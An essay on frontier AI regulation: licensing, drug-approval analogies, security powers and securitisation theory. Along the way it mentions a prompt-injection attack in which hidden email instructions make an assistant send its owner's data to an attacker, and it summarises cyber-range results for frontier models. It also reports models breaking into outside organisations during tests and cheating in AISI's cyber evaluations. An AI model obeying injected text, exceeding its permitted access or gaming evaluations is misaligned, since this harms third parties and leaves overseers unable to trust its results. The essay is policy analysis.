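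The argument starts from the fact that a model's new abilities can surprise its developer. A model's overall error rate tends to fall smoothly as developers add compute and data, but particular skills sometimes appear abruptly. The paper's examples are modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, though it acknowledges that other researchers dispute the pattern. Nobody can test a general model on everything it might do, and its abilities can grow after release, when customers train it further, connect it to new tools or discover better ways of prompting it. A developer can therefore test a model honestly and still release it without fully understanding what it can do.

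Once a model is in use, its safeguards are hard to make reliable. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding prompts that get round the refusals. An attacker can also hide instructions in an email that make an AI assistant send its owner's data to the attacker. Sometimes the harm depends on context that the developer can't see, since an advertiser or a propagandist may use the same persuasive paragraph. The reported bypass of Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026 was the kind of failure the paper had described three years earlier.

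Dangerous abilities also spread. In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create but very little to run, so many more people could misuse one than build one. A model can spread when its developer publishes the weights, somebody steals them or a rival reproduces the work. Meta gave its LLaMa model only to researchers who applied for access, but within a week users had posted the weights on several websites. Stanford researchers then used LLaMa and answers from an OpenAI model to try to copy ChatGPT for less than $600.

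Anderljung and colleagues concluded that rules for particular sectors, such as law enforcement or critical infrastructure, would miss some of the gravest risks, because criminals and hostile governments do not obey sector regulators. Checks have to come before release, while one company still controls the model. Anderljung and colleagues also wanted oversight during development, because a thief can steal a model before it is released.

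The risk of spread is the strongest reason to require permission in advance rather than rely on penalties afterward, but it applies more to some models than to others. Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. A hosted model, which runs only on the developer's servers, is easier to withdraw, as Anthropic showed when it disabled Fable 5 for everyone after a single letter. For hosted models, the case for prior approval has to rest on harm done before the developer disables the model, for instance by a user who has already saved a working attack on a hospital's software.

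The paper called for safety standards, registration and reporting, and some way of making developers comply. It suggested licensing deployment, and perhaps development, as one way to secure compliance, but did not demand it. Another option was an authority that punishes breaches. The paper said voluntary certification would probably not be enough, but it also warned against stifling innovation.

### Who carries the burden

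A threshold exempts nearly everyone from licensing. Anderljung and colleagues suggested starting with models trained on a very large amount of compute, perhaps more than any developer had yet used, and cited an estimate that 10^26 FLOP would qualify. Biden's executive order used the same figure three months later. Anthropic, arguing for third-party testing, likewise said a properly designed regime would exclude the vast majority of AI systems.

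That leaves a handful of companies, which already employ safety staff and can afford the paperwork. Whether the group stays small depends on the threshold lawmakers choose. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wants FAA-style testing for frontier AI releases* reports that Anthropic's June 2026 proposal would require outside testing for models above 10^25 FLOP, or from companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. The compute threshold is only a proxy for danger. It matches the EU's, which dozens of models have already exceeded.

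### What drug approval requires

Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares AI to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and takes aviation regulation as a model. Drugs are the more instructive comparison. Engineers can calculate much of what a wing will do, but chemists often have to test a molecule to learn whether it will damage the liver. Similarly, AI developers often have to test a new model to learn what it will do.

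In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell examine the comparison with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They define "approval regulation" as a system in which a product must go through a minimum of experiments and the government grants or refuses a licence based at least partly on the results. They doubt that this would transfer easily to frontier AI.

One doubt about licensing AI models the way the FDA approves drugs is how to define the product. An FDA approval covers a particular compound, at stated doses, for a stated use, and the tablet sold five years later should be the same as the one the company tested. A model's weights are just as definite on the day of release, but people use them with safeguards, tools and hidden instructions, any of which the developer may change the next week. SB 1047's rule on further training would have settled some cases, but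 it would not have covered a new tool that made an old model much better at hacking.

Approval also needs agreed endpoints, the outcomes a trial measures, such as how many cancer patients are alive after five years. For AI, researchers have tests of hacking and biological weapons capabilities, and Executive Order 14409 calls for a classified cyber threshold. But there is still no generally accepted score above which a model is too dangerous to release, and little history to show how much harm follows from a given score. The FDA can also weigh a drug's side effects against its benefit to a known group of patients. A general-purpose model has no such group, so its regulator might have to weigh faster medical research against a small chance of catastrophe.

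Drug trials normally move from a few dozen volunteers to hundreds or thousands of patients, often with a comparison group. Staged release is a rough equivalent in AI. Anthropic and OpenAI used it in 2026 when they gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6. But a trial estimates how often something happens, and the worst harms from AI might happen only once. Carpenter and Ezell stress this kind of uncertainty, in which nobody can put a sensible probability on the harm, and point out that the harm may also spread to people who never used the product.

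After approval, the FDA can require further studies or withdraw a drug, and manufacturers must report serious side effects. For AI, the EU can already seek a recall, and several laws require incident reports. Such powers could work better for hosted models than for drugs, because a developer can cut off every user within hours, while patients may still have recalled pills at home.

The missing endpoints are the most serious gap. Without them, an agency must rely on its own judgement to refuse a licence, and the developer has no clear standard for contesting the refusal. Drug regulation also developed in stages. American manufacturers had to submit safety evidence for new drugs from 1938, but Congress did not require well-controlled studies showing that the drugs worked until 1962. Carpenter and Ezell think that experience with other kinds of AI regulation, along with better tests, could overcome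 some of the difficulties. Their reasoning supports building up to a licence through testing and reporting more than it supports a full approval system now.

### The promise to pause

The main alternative to law has been for developers to limit themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that leading companies' policies set conditions for halting development and deployment if their safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic promised to pause in that situation in its Responsible Scaling Policy, but dropped the promise in Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026.

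Supporters of licensing argue that voluntary limits fail under competition. A company that stops alone loses customers and staff to rivals that carry on, and the public gains little if those rivals build the same thing a few months later. A promise to stop therefore becomes hardest to keep just when it is supposed to take effect. A legal rule would restrain the company's rivals too.

"Proof" is too strong, because both leading companies slowed down later in the year. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic announced in November that it was delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. But each company set the timing of its own pause and can decide when to resume. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA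 de frontera* notes that Amodei presented Anthropic's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

The year's accidents gave supporters of licensing a better argument. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several cases in which models broke into outside organisations, some during the AI companies' own security tests. Anthropic found three after reviewing 141,000 test runs. Google's Gemini got into three companies in May, which Google disclosed in September after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. The 2023 paper focused mostly on the risks after a model was released or stolen. These cases showed that a model can harm outsiders while its developer is still testing it, and a licence required only for release would not prevent that.

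### Two essays on 30 November

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would cover this earlier stage. Developers would have to assess risks when they begin training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as when they release it. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. The government could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, describes this power as "subject to a defined administrative process".

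That is in substance a licensing system, or close to one, and it goes further than Anthropic's position in the summer. The company's June framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed that the government be able to "block or deter the deployment" of models with a significant risk of catastrophe, and warned against heavy-handed power. Anthropic's draft bill also contains a blocking power. The proposal in the November essay also covers training and use inside the company. Drug law is a precedent for acting this early. An American company must submit its plans to the FDA before it first gives an experimental drug to a human volunteer, and the agency can stop the trial.

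Amodei also wants outside evaluators to work inside every frontier company with access like an employee's, which Diario TI compares to bank supervision. To address recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement, he proposes a waiting period. A much more capable new model could not help develop the next one for 60 to 90 days, except on safety work, and an agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. A qualified agency would also set capability thresholds, and developers could not train or deploy models past them without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on compute, but he gives no figures, so the problem of endpoints remains.

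Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their essay a few hours later. They propose limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. These limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Before passing each capability threshold, a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards. For the first threshold, the main question would be whether people can still monitor what the model is doing.

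OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text (lower is better). The company calls it the closest thing it has to a model's IQ. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has conceded that the score is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's numbers because they come from its internal code.

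This essay does not show that Altman supports licensing. He and Brockman accept much of the reasoning, including the complaint that a cautious company cannot know whether its rivals are being equally careful, but they ask for shared standards among laboratories and give governments no specific role. They do not say who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Amodei's answer, quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

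Congress may be more receptive from January, when Democrats take control of both houses. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democratic leaders have joined calls for a bill but that they might get a cool response from the White House.

### Whether incumbents gain

When the head of a leading AI company asks for regulation, people reasonably wonder how he benefits. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes Amodei, who heads Anthropic, as asking the government to apply his own proposed rules to every frontier company. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video startup, argues that such rules suit laboratories with many lawyers, which can write the rules and then shut others out (reported in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026). Amodei had acknowledged in September, in *We Must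 Pace the Frontier* (2026), that Anthropic's support for regulation attracts accusations of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulator.

The usual reply is that small companies stay below the threshold. This answers part of Le Pogam's complaint, since a firm that builds video software on someone else's model would need no licence. It doesn't help a startup that wants to train a frontier model, which would need a licence just as it becomes a serious competitor. By then it would be spending so much on computing that it may be able to afford the testing. Delay is probably the greater threat, since Google can wait three months for a licensing decision more easily than a company with one product and little cash.

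Amodei's terms are a better defence than the threshold. An incumbent seeking protection would have good reason to ask for a federal law that overrides stricter state laws and shields compliant companies from lawsuits. In the passages thezvi quotes, Amodei says that federal law should mainly be a floor, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that complying with federal law should not protect a company from liability. His waiting period would also apply first to whichever company had built the most capable model, which may well be Anthropic.

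None of this rules out self-interest. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. One day's trading has many possible causes, but investors evidently did not see the delay as a disaster. Hot Air alleges that many of the organisations qualified to audit AI companies have financial or personal ties to Anthropic and its founders. The article is openly partisan, but such a conflict of interest would matter even if Amodei had no selfish motives. A licensing law could address it by barring testers from taking money from the companies they test, and paying them through a public fund or an industry-wide levy.

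### Whether regulators can judge a model

Another objection is that officials do not understand these systems well enough to license them. Drug regulation suggests a partial answer. Manufacturers must produce the evidence and the FDA's scientists examine it, so the agency does not have to invent drugs or run most of the trials. An AI agency could work the same way and hire outside testers for what it could not do itself.

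Independent experts with good access can also measure important things inside a frontier company that the public could not. WPXI reports that Anthropic let METR's researchers review internal data and interview staff, and that the researchers estimated the company was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. This does not show that outside experts could decide whether a particular model is safe to release, and METR had access by invitation.

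thezvi, who supports stronger regulation than Amodei does, doubts that the proposed checks would have teeth. A company that wanted to game a risk report could probably do so, and he says that Anthropic itself wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law while keeping a separate one for its real decisions. He adds that evaluators inside the companies have not received the full access that they were promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. A statute could compel access in a way that an invitation cannot, but somebody at the agency would still need to know what to ask for.

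If dangerous abilities appear unexpectedly and nobody can test for all of them, as Anderljung and colleagues argued in 2023, then even a very skilled regulator will sometimes license a dangerous model. They quoted Amodei as saying that a developer has to deploy a model "to a million people" before discovering some of what it can do. They therefore wanted developers to keep monitoring models after release and repeat the risk assessment when new information appeared. A licence on those terms would certify only that a model had passed the best tests available, and the agency would need the power to reopen its decision when the tests improved.

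## The case for security powers over frontier models

An authority that must reopen its decisions whenever the tests improve needs to act fast, and agencies that hold hearings and publish standards rarely do. Supporters of security powers would let defence and intelligence officials restrict a model within days, using existing laws and evidence that may stay secret. Their case has four premises. Some abilities of frontier models matter to national defence, and the proof of those abilities may be classified. Legislatures take years to pass a law, while models change in months. A release may also be impossible to undo, so an official who waits for certainty may be too late to restrict the model.

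The first premise is easiest to defend for cyberattacks. A government that spends years training people to break into foreign networks has an obvious interest in a product that does part of that work for anyone with an account. The worry that officials can't judge a model is also weaker here, because the NSA has for decades employed people to find and exploit software flaws.

### The 32-step attack

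The best public evidence comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests frontier models. It built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines across four subnets, or separate segments. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and has to steal data from a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* lists the skills involved, including surveying the network, stealing passwords, moving from one machine to the next and taking programs apart to see how they work. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the 32 steps. Each attempt may use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes.

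In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete attack. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer saved version of the same model. It finished the first range in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first range in 3 of 10.

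The newest published results for this range appear to be from July, in a joint assessment by the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). By then, four publicly released closed models, whose weights their developers keep private, had completed the attack. The best two succeeded in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* ranks OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol first, ahead of Mythos 5.

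The network is an easy target, though. It has no defenders or defensive software, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. The designers also built in a route to the database, which a real network may not have, and let the model skip the initial break-in. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once given access, but could not tell from the test how it would do against strong defences. In July AISI also reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, which is a reason to treat any single score with some care.

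More realistic tests give less alarming results. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) requires models to find their own way into a network and then spread through it. The models completed a fair share of the tasks, but they missed hidden entry points, performed inconsistently between runs and entered honeypots, which are decoy machines meant to catch intruders. The paper concluded in June that frontier systems were "not yet reliable end-to-end attackers".

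That verdict may already be dated. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular working with OpenAI, reports tests of OpenAI's September model on 226 challenges built on real systems. Astra solved 86, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but failed at the other 140. OpenAI placed Astra at its own "Critical" level for cyber risk. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model reaches that level if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

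There is strong evidence that models can attack networks like AISI's practice network, which small hospitals and town water companies may resemble more closely than large banks do. An official deciding whether to restrict a model would therefore not need proof that it could rob a large bank.

### Speed and secrecy

AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by how long an expert would take. It estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. California took nearly two years from the introduction of SB 1047 to have a frontier AI law in force. Over two years, task length would grow 8-fold at the slower rate and about 34-fold at the faster one. AISI warns that the longer estimates depend on only six tasks of eight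 hours or more, and that the curve is not a forecast. But even the slower rate is too fast for a legislature that wants to write a specific capability into a statute.

Export controls can take effect quickly. In Chamberlain Hrdlicka's *The Off Switch*, a lawyer at the firm calls the June action against Anthropic the fastest he has seen against a technology company in recent memory. He is uneasy about it because the company had no chance to fix the reported flaw first. Someone who believes a foreign intelligence service may already be using the model would see that speed as an advantage.

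Congress could pass a law that lets an agency suspend a model immediately and give its reasons within a week, so the need for speed doesn't by itself favour existing powers over new ones. But Congress had not passed such a law by June 2026, so an official with a plausible warning has to rely on existing law.

The argument for secrecy is more specific to security work. A good test of hacking ability might use unrepaired flaws that the NSA knows about. A public account of how someone got round a model's safeguards would teach others to do it. Publishing evidence that a hostile intelligence service was using the model might expose the informant or wiretap it came from. Publishing the benchmark would also let developers train their models to pass it, or to fail it if failing kept them out of the designated class.

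Secrecy causes problems even if every official is honest. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that classified criteria bypass the usual process, in which an agency publishes a draft standard for public comment. Outside researchers often find mistakes in AI tests, but they can't correct a test they have never seen. Reddy, in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, notes that a secret test also draws companies into a nominally voluntary scheme, since they have to ask whether it covers them.

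### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The most general argument for acting before harm occurs comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black one only by luck.

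In his main example, anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. In the imagined world, the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have wanted his colleagues to stop publishing. But he could hardly have persuaded them without explaining why, which would have spread the secret. Officials who want to keep their evidence about a model classified can claim to face a milder version of the same problem.

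The hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world economic output for over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition is the present state of the world, and it has three features. States cannot watch and intercept people well enough to stop every individual or small group from committing a serious crime. States also have no reliable way to cooperate when their vital interests conflict. Finally, human motives vary so much that a few people, whom Bostrom calls "the apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them.

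If mass destruction became as easy as in the glass-and-metal story, punishment would not be enough, because the people in the residual don't fear it. The state would have to notice anyone who began preparing an attack and stop them in time. Bostrom sketches a system that might do this, in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that upload continuously. Software classifies what the wearer is doing and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can ask for an explanation or send the police. He estimates that covering the whole world would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of global output.

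He also argues that such a system would take many years to build, while the warning might come only hours or days ahead. A government that waited to see the danger clearly would start too late, so it would have to build the system in advance, perhaps without using it fully.

Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He offers one reason for stronger policing and global governance but declines to judge whether it outweighs the reasons against them. He warns that constant surveillance could protect a despot from rebellion or let an intolerant majority impose its views, and that a bad ideology's capture of a world government might be impossible to reverse. Even an unused surveillance system would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism". His argument supports only the power to suppress acts that a very large supermajority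 strongly condemns.

On the public evidence, frontier cyber models are well short of a black ball. Stealing a database from 20 undefended machines is far less destructive than killing 15 percent of humanity, and Bostrom remarked that the cyberattacks of his day were dramatically less destructive than nuclear ones. Most people also don't condemn asking a model for help with code. Bostrom's hypothesis therefore can't justify restricting Fable 5 or its successors without a forecast of what later models will do.

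Bostrom offers some support for milder measures. He thinks restricting access to materials and equipment works well against some grey-ball threats but fails when the ingredients are already widely available. In biology, he suggests letting a few closely monitored companies supply DNA to order, instead of selling synthesis machines to anyone who wants one. Hosted AI models are already close to that arrangement.

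### What defenders lose

Defenders use the same models as attackers, so a restriction affects both. AISI describes a two-week exercise in which its staff used several frontier models to probe a test copy of its research platform. They found and fixed several real faults, including an unnoticed cloud setting that let malicious actors impersonate other users. When the June letter led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5, work of this kind had to stop or move to another model.

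A criminal, too, can open an account with another developer or run a model himself. If he can switch more easily than a hospital's three-person IT department, the restriction may leave the hospital worse off.

Supporters of security powers can answer that defenders would get access first. Executive Order 14409 does this with its trusted partners, and Anthropic did it with Project Glasswing. This answer works well for large utilities and banks, but less well for the volunteers who maintain free software that much of the internet depends on, because officials are unlikely to have them on a list. A government also has little reason to list another country's hospitals.

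### The encryption precedent

The United States has tried to contain a dual-use software technology before. In the early 1990s it treated strong encryption as a munition, and companies needed a licence to export it. The NSA had a serious reason for wanting this, because strong encryption could keep it from reading foreign messages.

In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann wrote PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal investigators spent about three years examining whether he had broken export law, and prosecutors closed the case in 1996 without charging him. Meanwhile, MIT Press had published the program's source code as a book, which officials did not try to stop. Volunteers in Europe later scanned a printed edition of a newer version and rebuilt the program from the pages.

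Companies that followed the rules generally exported weakened products, many of them with 40-bit keys, which have 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion) possible values. In 1995 a researcher in France took about eight days, using a network of ordinary workstations, to crack a message encrypted by the export version of Netscape's web browser. Foreign customers therefore had weaker protection, while people abroad who wanted to hide their communications could download PGP.

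President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's export rules in 1996, and his administration lifted most of the limits in 2000. Some software still supported the weakened export-grade encryption years later, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could force some current browsers and websites to fall back on it.

The controls probably delayed strong encryption in everyday products, and a few years of easier eavesdropping may have been very valuable to the NSA. But the controls never kept the technology from foreigners who wanted it, and they made ordinary users less safe.

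### Where the off switch stops working

The encryption rules are a poor precedent for hosted models. Users of a hosted model have nothing to copy, unlike people who had PGP on a disk. The June restriction therefore took effect at once, which the encryption rules never did.

It becomes a good guide again once the weights are public. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that an open release permanently ends a developer's ability to monitor users, ban them or repair safeguards. The best open models AISI had tested by early July trailed the closed frontier by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. A full attempt at the 32-step attack cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, compared with roughly $85 with Opus 4.6.

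GLM-5.2 got only to step 11 on average. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, reached step 17 and completed the attack once in 10 attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Moonshot then released the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. One success in ten is a small sample, and also less reassuring than it sounds. If the true rate were 10 percent, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about 65 percent of the time. (On a real network, the early failures might alert somebody.)

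The closed models still had a large lead on harder work. UK AISI / CAISI also tested models on 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The most capable models turned an average of 20 flaws into attacks that could run any code the attacker chose, while Kimi K3 turned none. Restricting a leading American model can therefore delay some people's access to a real capability.

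How long a restriction works depends partly on people the US government cannot control. It stops working if someone steals the weights or a foreign laboratory publishes an equally capable model. AISI treats the months by which open models lag closed ones as time for defenders with access to the strongest closed systems to prepare. By that reasoning, a restriction that denies those defenders access wastes much of the time it gains.

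## The case against treating AI as a security emergency

Many critics of security powers accept that the danger from AI is real. Supporters ask who can act on it fastest, but critics are more interested in what an official gains by calling it a matter of national security. The official may be able to keep evidence secret or skip a hearing, and people who would normally object may keep quiet. Much of this criticism draws on a theory that scholars in Copenhagen developed in the 1990s with the Cold War in mind.

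### How an issue becomes a security matter

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitisation in *Security* (1998). Some issues lie outside politics. Others are political, which means that a government makes decisions and spends money on them under the usual rules, while people debate them in public. Securitisation moves an issue beyond those rules.

Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) describes the steps of securitisation. A "securitising actor", usually someone with authority such as a minister, declares that a threat endangers the survival of a "referent object", the thing to be protected. The referent object is often the state, but it can be an industry, a religious community or the climate. The actor asks for emergency measures, and an audience accepts or rejects the claim. Until the audience accepts it, the actor has made only a "securitising move".

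Declaring something a security threat is a speech act, the philosopher J. L. Austin's term for words used to do something as well as describe it. A person at a wedding marries by saying "I do". Similarly, a minister who calls something a security threat claims a right to deal with it by unusual means.

Emil Michael's March 2026 memorandum about Anthropic fits this pattern fairly well. Michael was the actor, military operations were what he wanted to protect, and Anthropic's supposed control over Claude was the threat. The measure was to exclude the company from defence work. His audience disagreed about the threat. Hegseth accepted the claim and two of three appeals judges thought the worry reasonable, but Judge Lin did not.

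A securitised threat can still be real, because an audience can accept a true claim as easily as a false one. Since 2001 governments have treated terrorism as the emergency even though traffic accidents kill more people each year, but terrorists are still real. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) explain in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* that a successful securitisation shows only that somebody portrayed the threat persuasively. Proving that the government securitised Fable 5 therefore does not prove that Fable 5 was safe.

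McDonald, in *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, finds the theory too narrow because it concentrates on what powerful people say, on the moment when they intervene and on the naming of threats. The June letter to Anthropic supports him on the first two points. Lutnick wrote to one company without first having to persuade the public, and the controls took effect before any wider audience could accept or refuse them. The letter also followed two months in which officials had worried about Mythos Preview and drafted an order on new models. Some scholars, as Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also mention, count an issue as securitised when officials handle it as a threat, whatever they say about it. The June action clearly meets this broader definition.

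### Why Wæver wants less security

Wæver's 1995 essay *Securitization and Desecuritization* argues that people are best off when they no longer need to think about a problem in terms of security or insecurity. He disagreed with the common assumption that more security is better, and his slogan was "less security, more politics!" In his usage, people have security when they face a serious threat and have some measure against it, and insecurity when they face the threat without one.

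His main reason is that, in practice, "something is a security problem when the elites declare it to be so", and anyone who challenges those elites faces an opponent who can change the rules at any time. He was thinking of Eastern Europe, where communist governments treated almost any contact between their citizens and the West as a danger to the system. Reformers had to keep their demands small enough that governments wouldn't treat them as a security threat. Western supporters of détente tried to help by removing some of the threats those governments used as an excuse, so that disputes over trade or culture could become ordinary disagreements. In 1989 the ruling parties stopped believing their own claims, and the appeal to security no longer worked.

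Wæver also thought that the word "security" carries assumptions about defence and the state. In the 1980s environmental campaigners began to call pollution a security problem, because the label attracts money and attention. He doubted that this was wise, because security policy had developed around conflicts in which one side tries to impose its will on another, whereas most environmental damage is unintended. The label also suggests that the state should take charge, which may be the wrong way to deal with the problem.

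His objection applies to some AI dangers much better than others. A foreign intelligence service that uses a model to break into a power company is a traditional adversary, and the state is the obvious defender. A hospital program that recommends the wrong dose isn't trying to impose its will on anyone, and the hospital needs a competent engineer and perhaps a regulator. The break-ins that AI agents committed during tests in 2026 are harder to classify, because they damaged outsiders much as an attacker would, but much of the remedy is better engineering inside the companies.

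Some scholars reject Wæver's preference altogether and argue that the climate crisis is so serious that governments ought to securitise it, because nothing else will release enough resources. People who expect AI to cause a catastrophe could make the same argument for securitising AI.

### Threats and risks

Researchers on climate policy described a middle position between emergency and ordinary politics before anyone applied it to AI. A speaker can describe a danger as a threat, meaning direct harm, often by an identifiable enemy, or as a risk, meaning conditions that might lead to harm. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells adapt this distinction from the climate research. The table applies it to a hypothetical model that can find flaws in hospital software.

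| Framing | What the speaker emphasises | What the speaker asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | A hostile state is about to use the model against hospitals | Immediate suspension of access, with the evidence kept secret |
| Risk | Models of this kind make break-ins easier, whoever attempts them | Tests before release, incident reports and a margin for error |
| Ordinary politics | Safer software costs money that hospitals could spend on nurses | A compromise between the two uses of the money |

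Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells looked for these ways of talking in 25 American texts from government bodies, scientific organisations and experts, and the press. They tagged passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "militarization", and recorded how often each code occurred and which codes occurred together.

The clearest contrast in Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's analysis is between two official documents. "Militarization" made up 10.67 percent of all codings in the 2019 report of the National Security Commission on AI, a body that advised the president and Congress, but 1.60 percent in Biden's Executive Order 14110. "Regulation" made up 3.34 percent in the commission's report and 20.32 percent in the order. The commission also referred to China 696 times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that defence and security bodies tend to describe AI as a threat, while the White House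 under Biden described it as a risk to manage. Two of the texts, including a 2024 State Department statement, described it as neither.

These numbers can't support much more than that. The main comparison is between two documents that differ in author, purpose, year and administration, so nobody can tell which difference explains the result. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that the president's politics might matter as well as the institution, but call the evidence on this inconclusive. They also chose government documents that already discussed AI in connection with security or risk, so the sample is a poor guide to how often officials talk this way. They use only CNN and the New York Times to represent the press, and they name no texts from after 2024.

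The codes also don't distinguish discussing military AI from being alarmed by it. The highest reported score for "militarization", 43.7 percent, belongs to *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a 2020 paper by the Congressional Research Service. The Service's briefings are neutral, but a paper about military AI will mention the military often.

A government can also use extraordinary powers while describing AI in calm language. Biden's order is the study's main example of a risk-based text, but the order's reporting rule for developers relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute. Hegseth threatened to use the same Act against Anthropic in February 2026. To judge whether a government has gone beyond normal politics, readers have to look at the legal basis of its measures as well as its vocabulary.

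### The same word in three places

*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) compares official policy texts from the US, the EU and China, dated 2023 to 2025, including the EU AI Act, Executive Order 14110 and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. A program recorded which terms appeared together within a moving window of 15 words. Guo and Zhang scored each pair, with 0 for terms that appear together no more often than chance would predict and 1 for terms that always appear together.

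In the European texts, the term closest to "safety" was "health" (0.517). In the American texts it was "robustness" (0.383), followed by "reliability" (0.342). The Chinese word *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was closest to "stability" (0.242). Guo and Zhang infer that the three governments are regulating different things under one name: the EU certifies products, the US tries to make engineered systems dependable, and China protects social order. They think this makes international coordination harder than one would expect from the shared vocabulary.

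The American result looks fragile. In Guo and Zhang's table, "robustness" occurs in just 15 windows. If the program moved the window one word at a time, as the counts suggest, a single use of a word would appear in exactly 15 windows. The finding that Americans think of safety as robustness may therefore depend on one sentence, and the same is true of "reliability". The European result rests on far more text, but "health and safety" is a stock phrase in European product law and would also score highly in regulations unrelated to AI. Guo and Zhang acknowledge that policy texts may differ from what officials do. This is a serious limitation for the United States, because Executive Order 14110 is no longer in force.

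Still, Guo and Zhang's account of Europe matches the law. European officials have described AI as a serious danger and responded mainly with documentation, assessments and a right to demand changes. Securitisation theory focuses on the moment when somebody declares a threat, so it does little to explain why the same alarm leads to documentation requirements in Brussels and an export-control letter in Washington. Guo and Zhang argue that existing institutions respond to the alarm with the methods they already know.

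### What a security framing allows

Secrecy is the easiest effect to document, because Executive Order 14409 relies on a classified test and on a framework that was still secret in mid-October. This adds to the secrecy that companies already practise. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) points out that developers conceal how they build their models while the military classifies how it uses them. An outside engineer may be unable to check either. Much of the public detail about the Pentagon's reasoning in March comes from Lin's ruling in a case that Anthropic had to bring.

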